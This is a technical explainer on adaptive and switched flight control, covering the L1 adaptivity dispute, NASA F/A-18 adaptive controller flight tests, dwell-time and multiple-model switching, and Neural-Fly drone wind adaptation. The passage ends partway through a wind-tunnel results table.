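These are good results, but the comparison in the table is weak because it sets L1 against no controller at all. L1 did much better, but the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adaptation. A well-designed fixed controller might also have landed the neutral aircraft, and the L1 system itself included some fixed damping in pitch and roll, according to the University of Illinois' *AirSTAR* page.

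### The dispute over whether L1 adapts

The worked example shows why critics doubted that L1 was adaptive. If the estimate is perfect, d̂ equals d, which by the plant's equation is x′ + x − u. Putting this into the filter gives

u′ = −ω(x′ + x)

and adding up both sides over time gives

u = −ωx − ω × (accumulated x) + a constant

This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the most common fixed controller in industry. It does not contain *a* or an estimate of *a*, so an engineer could have built it without a predictor or a learning rule.

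Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?*, prove more generally that, for linear plants with constant parameters, a standard model-reference controller with a filter at the plant input has an equivalent form that doesn't depend on the plant's parameters. They argue that adaptation is then unnecessary. A companion article, *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014), quotes another paper's statement, which it calls "unusually candid", that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". It adds that the calculations behind this statement do not prove that the L1 controller converges to the linear one.

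Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) make a different objection in *L1-Adaptive control*. For a simple plant whose states the controller can measure, they compare an ordinary model-reference controller with one that has the L1 filter, and conclude that the filter worsens both performance and robustness. Ortega also co-wrote this paper, but the two objections are independent, because the filter could make adaptation redundant and still give a good fixed controller.

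The proponents reject both papers. On its website, the University of Illinois group warns that readers will be misled and offers documents answering the claims one by one. A more technical response is *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers* (2014), by Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström, who had earlier replied to the Rohrs counterexample. They explain that L1 uses the same state predictor as an indirect model-reference controller but computes the command by solving a feedback loop. They also concede that when the controller adapts only to a disturbance at the input, the closed loop is linear, and "it may not be appropriate to call the controllers adaptive".

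Both sides accept that some forms of L1 are linear, but they still disagree about the forms that learn plant parameters and about whether the filter improves on older adaptive designs. The sampled rule in the worked example is entirely linear, and AirSTAR used a rule of this kind. The critics' description therefore probably fits the flights fairly well, as long as no control surface was at its limit.

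A flight test could settle part of this by subjecting L1 and a fixed controller of the same bandwidth to the same failures. *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, by Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, describes AirSTAR flights of a robust linear controller with and without adaptation, but the adaptive flights used CMRAC rather than L1.

Near-linearity is an advantage for safety because the designer can calculate how much delay the loop will tolerate. The F-15 team could do this only by holding the weights constant. But a nearly linear controller learns very little, since its estimate follows current conditions and it keeps no weights from one manoeuvre to the next. The AirSTAR results are therefore weak evidence about controllers that accumulate what they learn.

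### Two to four learned numbers on the F/A-18

NASA's other approach was to keep the learning but simplify it. In 2009 it asked outside researchers for ideas, and one recommendation was to use simple algorithms that would be easier to verify. Burken and colleagues report ten research flights in 2011 on the Full-scale Advanced Systems Testbed, a modified F/A-18.

As on the F-15, a dynamic inversion controller provided the baseline control and the adaptive part added corrections. In roll, the correction was θp, where p is the roll rate and θ is a single learned number. This correction can replace lost damping. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues describe three versions in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*.

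The simple version used the rule θ′ = Γep, where Γ is the learning rate and e is the difference between the reference model's roll rate and the aircraft's. In the simulator it learned too much when the pilot moved the stick rapidly or when no value of θ could remove the error. The control surfaces then reached their maximum speed and the loop became unstable.

The damped version added two safeguards. With fixed constants left out, its rule was

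θ′ = Γ(ep − νp²θ)/(1 + Np²)

The divisor, called normalisation, slows learning while the aircraft is rotating quickly. The term with ν is the optimal control modification, which Nhan Nguyen developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. It pulls θ towards zero, as the F-15's leak did, but the pull is proportional to the square of the roll rate instead of to the size of the error.

With the modification and a very high learning rate, the bracketed term must stay close to zero, so θp is close to e/ν. The learned correction is then ordinary proportional feedback with a gain of 1/ν, and an engineer can calculate its stability margins. Like L1, the scheme becomes nearly linear when it learns fast enough. It also leaves some error uncorrected, because θ can stay nonzero only while e is nonzero. On the F/A-18, the engineers set the learning rates as high as they could without side effects such as control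 surfaces reaching their maximum speed.

The disturbance version kept these safeguards, except for the modification on one pitch term, and learned a second number in each axis. It added this number directly to the command, so it could correct errors unrelated to damping.

The engineers simulated five failures, and the pilots rated the controllers under four of them. One removed 80% of the pitch damping, and another removed 117% of the roll damping, which turned it into a force that increased any roll. *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, describes the other two. In one, sideways stick movements also pitched the aircraft, and in the other, the left stabilator froze slightly away from trim. The pilots first moved into position behind another aircraft and then tracked it precisely.

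| Failure | Simple version | Damped version | Disturbance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch damping reduced | Better in moving into position, little change in precise tracking | About the same as simple | About the same as simple |
| Roll damping reversed | Better in moving into position, mixed in precise tracking | Similar, but with a severe roll oscillation on one attempt | Restored precise tracking to Level 1 |
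| Roll stick leaking into pitch | Small improvement | Further improvement for one of three pilots | Precise tracking rated the same as in the healthy aircraft |
| Left stabilator frozen | One of two pilots rated precise tracking one point better | Improvement lost | No better than damped |

The disturbance version did best overall, and its clearest gain was with the stick leak. Without adaptation, one pilot had rated the aircraft 6 for moving into position; with the disturbance version, his rating was within one point of the one he gave the healthy aircraft. The design makes this less surprising, because the leak adds an unwanted pitch command and the extra learned number can subtract such a command. Similarly, the lost damping corresponded closely to θ.

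When the stabilator was frozen, adaptation hardly changed the ratings, though the pilots could already fly the tasks well without adaptation. All the tests took place at one speed and height, with only two or three pilots for each failure.

Burken and colleagues judge that a much simpler controller gave improvements similar to those on the F-15. This supports using few learned parameters, but they have to match the failure.

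### When the pilot and the controller adjust together

The severe roll oscillation occurred with the damped version, which had more protection than the simple one. Pilot A was flying in formation with the roll damping reversed, and θ had already reached the value that cancelled the failure. Then the lead aircraft's wingtip vortex began to push his aircraft steadily into a roll. This gave the error e a constant bias that no value of θ could remove.

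The rule multiplies e by p, so with a positive bias, θ rises whenever the roll rate is positive. The first positive roll rate drove θ to zero, which brought the failure back. Two seconds later, another drove θ to the opposite of its correct value, which roughly doubled the failure and started the oscillation. Pilot A repeated the task, and the published rating comes from the second attempt, when he may have flown more gently.

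His flying technique had caused a milder version of the same problem in the pitch-damping tests. In turns he held the rudder against the roll, which also produced a steady roll error, and θ drifted. Pilot B used little rudder, and his learned roll values changed less, so the same software became a different controller for each pilot. Hanson and colleagues recommend a filter that removes steady signals before they reach the roll learning rule. They had already added one for pitch because long turns caused the same problem there.

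With the disturbance version, a different interaction occurred in the healthy aircraft. When Pilot A pulled hard to bring his sight onto the target, the extra learned number in pitch began to oscillate. Because it was added to his command, the aircraft's response to the stick kept changing and he made larger corrections, which disturbed the learning again. He rated the aircraft 5 for this part of the task and said he had to "back out of the loop a little bit". The engineers had switched off the optimal control modification for this pitch term to see whether normalisation was enough. Simulations suggest that switching the modification on would prevent the problem.

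Normalisation speeds up learning when motion is small. With the stabilator frozen, this made a learned value in the pitch axis jump whenever the pilot's input passed through zero, and one pilot reported a higher workload as a result.

These interactions are hard to detect from tracking error alone. With reduced pitch damping, the damped version brought Pilot A's tracking error to about the level of the healthy aircraft, but he still rated it 5, compared with 2 for the healthy aircraft without adaptation. A learning rule that reduces only the tracking error can make an aircraft less predictable, so the pilot has to work harder to get the same result.

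The simple version, which had gone unstable in the simulator, showed no significant side effects in flight. That is encouraging, but the instability in the simulator followed rapid stick movements, and a few flights with two or three pilots cannot show that pilots won't move the stick that way in an emergency.

### Later flights

*Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes a device that STI, an engineering company, developed to address the interaction with the pilot. When an oscillation seems imminent, the device reduces the effect of the stick and pushes back on the pilot's hand to signal that it is active. STI's *Flight Test Evaluations of SAFE-Cue* reports that test pilots from NASA, Boeing and the Calspan Corporation flew it with an adaptive controller on a Calspan Learjet. The design includes the pilot in the control loop, but it adds another gain that changes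 during flight.

L1's first flights with people on board were also on a Calspan Learjet, in tests by the US Air Force Test Pilot School, according to the University of Illinois' *Applications in Flight Control*. This Learjet can imitate the behaviour of other aircraft, including damaged ones. After two days of tests above 10,000 feet, the team made eight touch-and-go landings with the L1 controller engaged, some of them with simulated failures. Ackerman, Xargay and colleagues published the results in 2017 in *Evaluation of an L1 Adaptive Flight Control Law on Calspan's Variable-Stability Learjet*.

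Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011) recreated the Rohrs counterexample in flight on a small unmanned aircraft by adding dynamics that the L1 controller's design had left out. Their paper, *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, presents the flights as a validation of L1. One co-author, Lena Valavani, had worked on the original counterexample. The flights tested for the weakness that had mattered most in the older learning rules, though a fixed linear controller with enough margin should pass the same test.

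L1 had a more demanding role in NASA's Learn-to-Fly programme, which aimed to replace most wind-tunnel work by letting an aircraft build its own aerodynamic model in the air. The University of Illinois thesis *L1 adaptive control within Learn-to-Fly* describes flight tests in which L1 provided robustness while that model was still poor. The standard theory assumes a fixed reference system, so it first had to be extended to let the reference system change as the model improved.

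## Switching between controllers and operating regimes

The adaptive controllers in the flight programmes adjusted themselves gradually after a change. An engineer can instead prepare a separate controller for each operating regime and switch to the right one, which avoids poor control during the first seconds of learning. Gain scheduling does this when a sensor can identify the regime; otherwise, the system has to infer the regime from the plant's behaviour. In both cases, switching can make the loop unstable, even if each controller is stable when used without switching.

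### Two stable loops that diverge when switched

Suppose two numbers, x1 and x2, describe how far a plant is from its target, such as an angle and a rate of rotation in suitable units. They change according to one matrix when the first controller is in use and another when the second is:

A1 = [−0.1, 1; −10, −0.1]

A2 = [−0.1, 10; −1, −0.1]

With the first controller, x1′ = −0.1x1 + x2 and x2′ = −10x1 − 0.1x2. Each loop on its own oscillates with a period of about 2 seconds, and the oscillation halves in size every 7 seconds. An engineer who tested them separately would find both stable but poorly damped.

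On a graph with x1 across and x2 up, the first loop follows a shrinking ellipse about three times as tall as it is wide, and the second follows one about three times as wide as it is tall. If the state starts at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 under the first controller, it crosses the vertical axis at x2 = −3.0 a quarter-cycle later, after about 0.5 seconds. If the second controller takes over there, the next quarter-cycle carries the state along the wide ellipse to x1 = −9.1. Switching back to the first controller for another quarter-cycle takes it to x2 = 27. If the switching continues, each half-second multiplies the state by √10 × e^(−0.05), or about 3, so after 5 seconds it has grown about 60,000-fold.

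With the two controllers in the opposite order, the state is multiplied by about 0.3 every half-second and decays much faster than with either controller alone. The two cases have the same loops and switching rate and differ only in timing. Testing each controller separately, however thoroughly, would not reveal either result.

*Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) divides the field into three problems, which are stability under any switching sequence, stability under useful classes of sequences, and the construction of sequences that stabilise the system. A system is stable under any switching sequence if a single Lyapunov function decreases whichever controller is in use, because switching then cannot make the function rise. For linear loops, *Stability of switched systems* (Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse) gives an algebraic condition on the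 matrices that guarantees such a function. Pairs of stable matrices that give the same product in either order satisfy this condition, but A1 and A2 do not.

### Dwell time and the cost of waiting

The usual remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time that a controller must stay in use before another may replace it. For A1 and A2, a sufficient dwell time follows from two energy-like quantities:

E1 = 10x1² + x2²

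E2 = x1² + 10x2²

With the first controller in use, the cross terms cancel and E1′ = −0.2E1, so E1 shrinks by the factor e^(−0.2T) in T seconds. E2 does the same with the second controller. The state itself does not jump at a switch, but the relevant energy changes from one quantity to the other, and the new one can be up to ten times the old. That worst case occurs on an axis. One stay followed by one switch therefore multiplies the energy by at most 10e^(−0.2T), which is below 1 if

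T > ln(10)/0.2 ≈ 11.5 seconds

This calculation assumes the worst case at every switch, but it barely overestimates the dwell time this pair needs. If switches occur every 11.42 seconds, always at the worst point of the cycle, the state still grows by about 1% each time. Better damping shortens the dwell time far more than a finer calculation does. If both loops decayed ten times as fast, the dwell time would fall to 1.15 seconds.

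A sufficient dwell time exists for any finite set of stable linear loops. Landau and colleagues give a theorem for computing one by solving a set of matrix inequalities. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) looks for shorter bounds for pairs of two-variable loops like the one above.

The strict minimum on the time between switches can also be relaxed to an average. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems having stable and unstable* (2009) credits A. Stephen Morse and João Hespanha with the concepts of dwell time and average dwell time. An average dwell time allows a few quick switches if long stays make up for them. Some results also allow unstable loops. *Stability of Bimodal Planar Switched Linear Systems with Both Stable and Unstable* (2021) pairs the dwell time in a stable loop with a "flee time", the longest stay permitted in an unstable one.

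A dwell time is easiest to accept when the plant changes between known regimes and every controller can keep it safe for a while. After a sudden failure, the controller in use may no longer be stable. If the error doubles every 3 seconds, it grows 14-fold during a wait of 11.5 seconds. The X-15's final oscillation lasted about 17 seconds before the aircraft broke up, so a wait of that length would have used most of the time available. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, warn that performance may become unacceptable before the next permitted switch, and that the state of a nonlinear plant may grow without limit in finite time.

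### The jump at handover

In the example of A1 and A2, the state moves smoothly through every switch. A real handover can also make the command jump, because many controllers keep a running total of past errors and a newly engaged controller may start with the wrong total.

Suppose the shower's old controller holds the valve at 6 units. The new controller multiplies the current error by a gain of 0.2 and adds its own running total, which starts at zero. If the water is 1 degree too cold at the handover, the new command is 0.2 units, so the valve moves by 5.8 units. With b at 3, the water becomes about 17 degrees colder. This can happen even if the new controller's settings are excellent for the new regime.

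Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, which matches the new controller's command to the old one's at handover. Setting the new controller's total to 5.8 makes its first command 6 units, and it then corrects the remaining error at its normal rate. *Control Using Logic-Based Switching* (Morse, 1995) describes two ways to do this. The designer can reset the new controller's internal state at each switch, or build all the controllers as one system with a shared internal state and a continuous output. If the controllers instead run in parallel without a shared state, an idle one may keep adding up an error it cannot reduce, and its unused command can drift without limit.

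Switching between A1 and A2 causes divergence even without any jump, so bumpless transfer does not remove the need for a dwell time. Bumpless transfer also briefly preserves the old command, which may be wrong after a failure. The F-15 programme faded back to the conventional controller over one second, as a compromise between a jolt and a delay.

### Weights fitted to the old regime

If a learning controller has no separate settings for each regime, its weights start every new regime with values that suited the last one. Take a single learned bias, a constant that the controller adds to its command. Suppose the new regime needs a value 3 units away, and learning has a time constant of 4 seconds, meaning that the remaining difference shrinks by about 63% every 4 seconds. After t seconds the bias is still off by

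3 × e^(−t/4)

which is 1.1 units after 4 seconds and 0.3 after 9.2 seconds. The controller keeps adding this wrong correction to the command while it learns.

Just after a change of regime, the learned value may be worse than no learning. If the old regime needed +1.5 and the new one needs −1.5, a controller that had learned the old regime perfectly is off by 3 units, compared with 1.5 for one that had learned nothing and stayed at 0.

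Repeated changes can prevent the bias from ever reaching the right value. If the plant alternates between these two regimes every 5 seconds, the bias settles into a cycle, starting each regime about 2.3 units off and ending it about 0.7 off. Faster learning would reduce this error but increase sensitivity to noise and delay.

### Forgetting

Adjusting the bias to a new regime overwrites the old value. If the plant returns to the old regime, as a polymer plant does when it goes back to an earlier product grade, the controller needs another 9.2 seconds to get within 0.3 units. Neural network researchers call severe loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

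A network with many weights can store more than one regime, but the regimes interfere if they use the same weights. Consider a network with two features, whose values are (1, 0.4) in slow flight and (0.4, 1) in fast flight. The usual learning rule changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so during fast flight the two weights move in the ratio 0.4 to 1. For every unit by which this changes the network's output in fast flight, it changes the output for slow flight by

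(1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1)/(0.4² + 1²) ≈ 0.69 units

If the network learns a correction of 3 units in fast flight, its output for slow flight shifts by 2.1 units, although no data from slow flight supported the change. Tracking in fast flight may look perfect, and the loss of accuracy in slow flight goes unnoticed until the aircraft slows down.

If the two regimes had features of (1, 0) and (0, 1), learning in one would neither disturb nor help the other, and the stored weights could become out of date. If a valve wears for six months while a plant makes one product, the weights for another product still describe the valve as it was before the wear. Designers therefore have to decide which knowledge the regimes should share. Some forgetting is also useful, since an aircraft that has lost part of its tail will not return to its undamaged state during that flight.

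### A bank of models and a supervisor

Multiple-model adaptive control stores knowledge of several regimes and uses data to choose among them. In *Improving Transient-Response of Adaptive-Control Systems Using Multiple Models and Switching* (1994), Narendra and Balakrishnan started from the well-known problem that adaptive control responds poorly when adaptation begins. Their *Adaptive control using multiple models* (1997) described a general method in which the controller identifies which of several environments it is in.

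If a stored model's learned bias is within 0.2 units of the correct value, the system has an estimate that accurate as soon as it selects the model. Learning from 3 units away would take almost 11 seconds to get that close.

The method has three parts. The first is a bank of models that receive the same commands and measurements as the plant and each predict what it will do. The second is a score for each model, usually a running total of its squared prediction errors in which older errors count for less. The third is a supervisor, a program that runs the plant with the controller designed for the model with the lowest (best) score.

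If the supervisor always followed the lowest score, two models with similar scores could make it switch back and forth very rapidly. Hysteresis prevents this by requiring a clear advantage. In the version that Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse study in their 2003 paper, the supervisor switches only when

(1 + h) × lowest score ≤ score of the model in use

where h is a positive constant. With h = 0.5, the score of the model in use must be at least 1.5 times the lowest score. Unlike a dwell time, hysteresis lets the supervisor react at once if the evidence is strong.

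A shower with two models shows how this works. One model assumes that a unit of valve turn changes the water temperature by 1 degree (b = 1), and its controller uses K = 0.5. The other assumes b = 5 and uses K = 0.1. At every step, the supervisor halves each model's old score and adds its latest squared prediction error. The true b was 1 but has just risen to 5. After earlier adjustments, the first model's score is 0.2 and the second's is 10.

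| Step after the change | Water error | Score for b = 1 | Score for b = 5 | Controller used next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0° | 0.2 | 10 | K = 0.5 |
| 1 | −1.5° | 4.1 | 5.0 | K = 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25° | 11.1 | 2.5 | K = 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.1° | 6.3 | 1.3 | K = 0.1 |

The old controller makes the error grow for two steps, because bK is 2.5. The supervisor then switches, and the error halves at each step. If the scores kept old errors at full weight and the second model had accumulated a score of 100, the switch would take five steps and the error would reach 7.6 degrees. A shorter memory would speed up the response but make the choice more sensitive to random noise.

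Hysteresis also limits how often the supervisor can switch. For m models, Hespanha and colleagues prove that over any interval

number of switches ≤ 1 + m + m × ln(R)/ln(1 + h)

where R is the lowest score at the end divided by the lowest score at the start. The formula applies to scores that never decrease, so scores with forgetting need rescaling first. With two models and a tenfold increase in the lowest score, the limit is 14 switches for h = 0.5 and 9 for h = 1. A larger h means fewer switches but makes the supervisor slower to leave a bad controller. The same three researchers describe this conflict in *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*: the supervisor should follow the smallest prediction error, but too much switching can destabilise the loop.

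One of several simulations in that paper involves a flexible robot arm with an unknown load of up to 0.1 kilograms and a sensor at an unknown position between 40 and 60 centimetres along it. Eighteen ordinary controllers covered the whole range, even though the load and sensor position varied during the run. In another simulation, the resistance and load of an electric motor changed suddenly, and the supervised controller tracked the desired speed with only brief bursts of error at the changes. These are good results for transients, but every change was within the range the designers had prepared for.

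The bank can become very large, since four values for each of five unknown quantities give 1,024 models. In *Second Level Adaptation Using Multiple Models*, Han and Narendra observe that the schemes of the 1990s generally needed many models, which did not really cooperate. Some of these schemes added adaptive models to the fixed ones, so that switching gave a quick, rough answer and learning refined it. Hespanha and colleagues themselves advise designers to use a very complex switched controller only if a simpler robust one will not do.

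### When the supervisor chooses badly

Each controller in a bank is designed for a different regime, so the bank usually contains some that would destabilise the plant in its current regime. The supervisor may select one of these when the data are poor or when no model fits.

Data are often poor in quiet operation. While the shower holds steady, the scores depend mostly on sensor noise. Suppose the true b is 5 and K = 0.1 is in use, but noise happens to give the model with b = 1 the best score. The supervisor changes K to 0.5, and each error becomes 1.5 times as large as the last. The growing error soon provides enough information to show that the model is wrong, much as in the bursting described earlier. The shower recovers after a brief disturbance, but a machine close to a safety limit may not.

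The bank can also lack a suitable model. Suppose someone has swapped the shower's pipes, so the true b is −1. When the valve turns by 1 unit, the model with b = 1 is wrong by 2 degrees and the model with b = 5 is wrong by 6, so the supervisor chooses the first model's controller, K = 0.5. Both controllers make the error grow, but K = 0.5 multiplies it by 1.5 at each step and K = 0.1 by 1.1, so the model with the better score leads to the worse controller. Anderson's survey describes a related danger, that a model may fit the data under one controller but predict poorly under the next.

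Some supervisors do not use models. Morse describes prerouted switching, in which the supervisor tries the controllers in a fixed order and moves to the next when a measure of the error grows too large. He can prove that, under suitable conditions, this search stops at a controller that works. However, the plant may first have to run under every bad controller earlier in the list, and Morse does not expect the method to perform well with a large set of controllers.

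The classical proofs for supervisors with models give little information about how long a bad choice may last. *A least-square method for non-asymptotic identification in linear switching control* (2024) notes that such a supervisor may never settle on the true model, and that existing results do not account for transients. In *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, Sun and Jadbabaie (2026) set out to quantify the search time. Their earlier method could keep an unstable controller in use for a number of consecutive steps proportional to N², where N is the number of candidates.

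A new algorithm divides time into episodes of equal length and uses one controller in each. It adds a small random signal to the command so that the data stay informative. From the first few measurements in an episode, it estimates the state that the previous controller left behind and predicts how that state should decay if the current controller suits the plant. A large difference from this prediction at the end of the episode suggests that the controller is destabilising. A second test checks whether the data fit the controller's own model.

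The algorithm combines the two tests into a score. It chooses the controller for the next episode by average score, with a bonus for controllers it has tried less often. After a set number of episodes, it commits to the controller it has used most. With N candidate controllers, the number of steps it needs to find the right one grows roughly as N(log N)², much more slowly than N² when N is large.

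This is faster, but the algorithm first tries every candidate for one full episode, including those that destabilise the plant. If an unstable loop grows by 5% per step and an episode lasts 50 steps, the state grows about 11-fold. Three such controllers in a row could multiply it by about 1,500. The theory guarantees only a two-in-five chance that the instability test will catch a destabilising controller in any one episode. It also assumes that the plant is linear and that one of the N models is exactly right. Real actuators would reach their limits long before a 1,500-fold increase, and the linear theory would no longer apply.

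### A gain budget for updating a neural controller

Changing a neural network controller's weights while it runs is also a form of switching, because each set of weights is a different controller. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) proposes a rule for when new weights may take over. The rule limits how strong the new controller may be according to how far the plant is from its target at that moment, and it requires no minimum dwell time.

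"Gain" here has a broader meaning than in the shower example. It is a bound on the ratio of the total size of a system's output, over all time, to the total size of its input. The plant must have a finite gain, so it must already be stable, possibly with the help of a fixed conventional controller, before the neural network adds a correction.

The controller estimates the disturbance by subtracting a model's prediction from the measured state, then gives this estimate to the network as input. If the model is exact, the effects of the network's own commands cancel out of its input, so they cannot feed back and grow. Any network with a finite gain is then safe if its weights stay fixed. Some network designs guarantee a finite gain for every choice of weights.

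An update interrupts this arrangement. The new network starts with an empty memory and receives the current state of the plant as if it were a fresh disturbance. If γF is the gain of the plant, γM the gain of the new network and |x| the size of the state at the update, the restart can add at most

γF × (γM + 1) × |x|

to the total size of the states that follow. The 1 represents the plant's response to its own starting state, and γM represents the response to the network's commands. Saccani and colleagues require this amount to stay within a budget r that the designer sets for that update. They also require a fixed upper limit on the gain of every network.

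Rearranging the condition gives the largest gain that the new network may have:

γM ≤ r/(γF × |x|) − 1

With a plant gain of 2 and a budget of 1, the limits are as follows.

| Size of the state at the update | Largest gain allowed for the new controller |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 or more | no update |

When the state is small, a strong new controller can take over because it has little to amplify. At a state of 0.5, the plant's own response uses up the whole budget, so the old network has to remain in control.

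The designer needs a separate budget for each update. Most versions of the theorem require these budgets to shrink fast enough that their total size is finite, so even infinitely many restarts add only a finite amount. But shrinking budgets make later updates harder. If the budget starts at 1 and falls by 10% with each update, it is 0.12 after twenty updates, and the state must be below 0.06 for any new network to qualify. A version for persistent disturbances allows a constant budget but guarantees only that the state stays bounded.

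The paper bases two algorithms on the condition. The first tries to update the network at fixed times. At each attempt, it measures the state, calculates the permitted gain and searches for new weights within that limit. If the formula gives no positive gain, the old network stays in use until the next attempt.

The second algorithm fixes the maximum gain in advance and waits until the state is small enough. With a maximum gain of 4, a plant gain of 2 and a budget of 1, it waits until the state is no larger than 0.1. Waiting saves computing time when no update would be possible, but the wait has no fixed upper limit.

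In both cases the computer finds the weights by simulating the plant over a short future period and reducing a chosen cost function. Stability depends on the gain limit, not on finding the best weights, so the computer can stop the search early and still use the result. This is especially useful when the controller has only a fraction of a second to compute its output.

Saccani and colleagues tested the first algorithm in two simulations. In one simulation, two robots had to pass through a narrow valley without hitting the sides or each other. The controller attempted an update every 0.1 seconds. Over 50 runs, its average cost was 35.1% lower than that of a network trained beforehand and left fixed. When sudden pushes disturbed the robots, the reduction was 40.3%.

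In the other simulation, a robot followed a circular path while avoiding two moving obstacles. The controller attempted an update at every step, running 100 rounds of optimisation each time. Its cost was lower and less variable than that of either the fixed network or a planner that repeatedly calculated a sequence of future commands and used only the first.

The two simulations are good evidence that updating the weights improves performance. They are weaker evidence for the gain condition, because neither compares the algorithm with the same updates made without that condition. The support for the algorithm's safety comes from the proof, so it depends heavily on the proof's assumptions.

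After damage, the hardest assumption to meet is that the plant with its fixed controller is still stable and the designer still has a valid upper bound on its gain. Suppose damage raises the true plant gain from 2 to 10, but the computer still uses 2. At a state of 0.1, the computer would permit a new network with a gain of 4, although the formula with the correct plant gain would permit no update. If the damage makes the plant unstable even with its fixed controller, as a large enough loss of pitch stability would have done on the F-15, no finite bound exists and the theorem no longer applies.

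The model must also be exact. If it is wrong, part of the network's command appears in the disturbance estimate and returns to the network as input. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the product of the gains around such a loop is below 1. For a network with a gain of 4, it therefore guarantees stability only if the model error has a gain below 0.25. Saccani and colleagues do not include a margin for model error or update the model, and leave both to future work.

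This adaptation is also narrower than on the F-15. The computer recalculates the network's weights as goals, obstacles and disturbances change, but it uses an existing model and does not learn the plant's new behaviour. The method therefore suits an undamaged robot with a new task better than an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail. After such a failure, the state is likely to be large and the model wrong, so the algorithm may block an update when it is most needed, or allow one based on a gain bound that no longer holds.

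## Drones whose deep networks adapt in flight

The networks on NASA's F-15 had 23 weights, all of which could change in flight. A deep network, which has several layers between input and output, has thousands of weights, and the usual stability proofs cover only its last layer. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology avoided this problem by training a deep network on the ground and adjusting only 12 numbers in the air. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022), they tested the method on a four-rotor drone in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, about 44 km/h.

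### Twelve minutes of training data

The force of the wind on a drone depends on how the drone is moving and on the wind itself. Neural-Fly separates the two:

wind force ≈ φ(x) · a

Here x is the drone's velocity, its tilt and the commands to its motors. The network calculates the features φ(x), and the coefficients a describe the current wind. Each of the three directions of force has four features, which makes 12 coefficients. The network's weights, about 6,900 of them, stay fixed in flight.

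The drone collected training data by flying random routes for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from zero to 6.1 metres per second. This gave 36,000 readings. For each one, the researchers worked out the wind force by comparing the measured acceleration with what the motors and gravity alone would have produced. Training then took five minutes on a desktop computer.

Each round of training uses data from one wind condition. The program finds the coefficients that best fit one batch of readings, then adjusts the network so that the same coefficients also fit a second batch. Over many rounds, the network tends to learn features that can be recombined for a new wind by adjusting a few coefficients.

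A drone leans into the wind, so its tilt reveals which wind it is in. The network could memorise a separate output for each tilt angle, which would fit the training data but fail when the drone tilted the same way in a different wind. To prevent this, a second network learns to identify the wind from the first network's features alone, and the training penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds.

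### The update formula

In flight, the controller subtracts its estimate of the wind force from its command and keeps correcting the coefficients. For one feature and one direction, the rule is

a′ = −λa − (P/R)·φ·(φa − y) + P·φ·s

where y is the measured wind force and s combines the errors in position and velocity. The first term is a leak, as in sigma-modification. The second corrects the coefficient when the predicted force differs from the measured one, as in indirect adaptation. The third responds to the tracking error, as in direct adaptation. (The paper's supplement prints a step-by-step version with the opposite sign on the third term, but the plus sign matches the proof.)

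P acts as a learning rate that adjusts itself:

P′ = −2λP + Q − P²φ²/R

The designer sets Q higher if the wind changes quickly and R higher if the measurements are noisy. With Q = 4, R = 1, λ = 0.1 and a constant feature of 1, P settles near 1.9. Without the tracking term, the coefficient then covers about 63% of the remaining distance to its final value every half-second. Because of the leak, that final value is 95% of the true one.

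If the feature drops to zero, the data contain no information about its coefficient, and P rises to Q/(2λ) = 20. The rule then responds about ten times as strongly to the first useful reading, so it adapts faster to a new condition but is also more affected by noise in that reading.

The tracking term is there for stability. Let ã be the error in the coefficient, M the drone's mass and K the ordinary feedback gain, so that M·s′ = −K·s − φã. In the energy-like quantity

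V = M·s² + ã²/P

the first part contributes −2φãs to the rate of change, and the tracking term contributes +2φãs through the second. They cancel, much as k did in the proof for the one-gain plant. O'Connell and colleagues warn that simply attaching an estimator to a controller without this term can destabilise the loop.

### What the stability result covers

The theorem states that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

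C₁·|d| + C₂·|ε| + C₃·(λ|a| + |a′|)

where d is the part of the wind force that the features cannot represent, ε is the measurement noise, and a and a′ are the true coefficients and their rate of change. Each quantity takes its largest value over the flight. The leak keeps the result valid without persistent excitation, at the cost of the term λ|a|. After a sudden gust, the calculation in effect starts again with a larger coefficient error, which then decays.

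This result is stronger than the usual one for neural networks, which guarantees only that the error ends up near zero. But the paper gives no numerical values for C₁, C₂ and C₃, and the theorem does not limit d. If a gust tips the drone into attitudes that the training flights never reached, the features may fit badly, which would increase the permitted error.

The theorem also assumes that the commanded force acts at once. On the real drone, the learning controller ran 50 times a second, and software and communication added a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds. A conventional autopilot with fixed gains then had to tilt the drone before the rotors could push it in the right direction. A delay can destabilise a loop that was proved stable without it, as happened with the one-gain plant. The evidence that this controller tolerates its delays comes from the flights.

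### Results in the wind tunnel

The drone flew a figure of eight, 2.5 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, once every 6.28 seconds. The table gives its average distance from the intended path, in centimetres, over six laps.

| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gains with an accumulated-error term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
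| Incremental dynamic inversion | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
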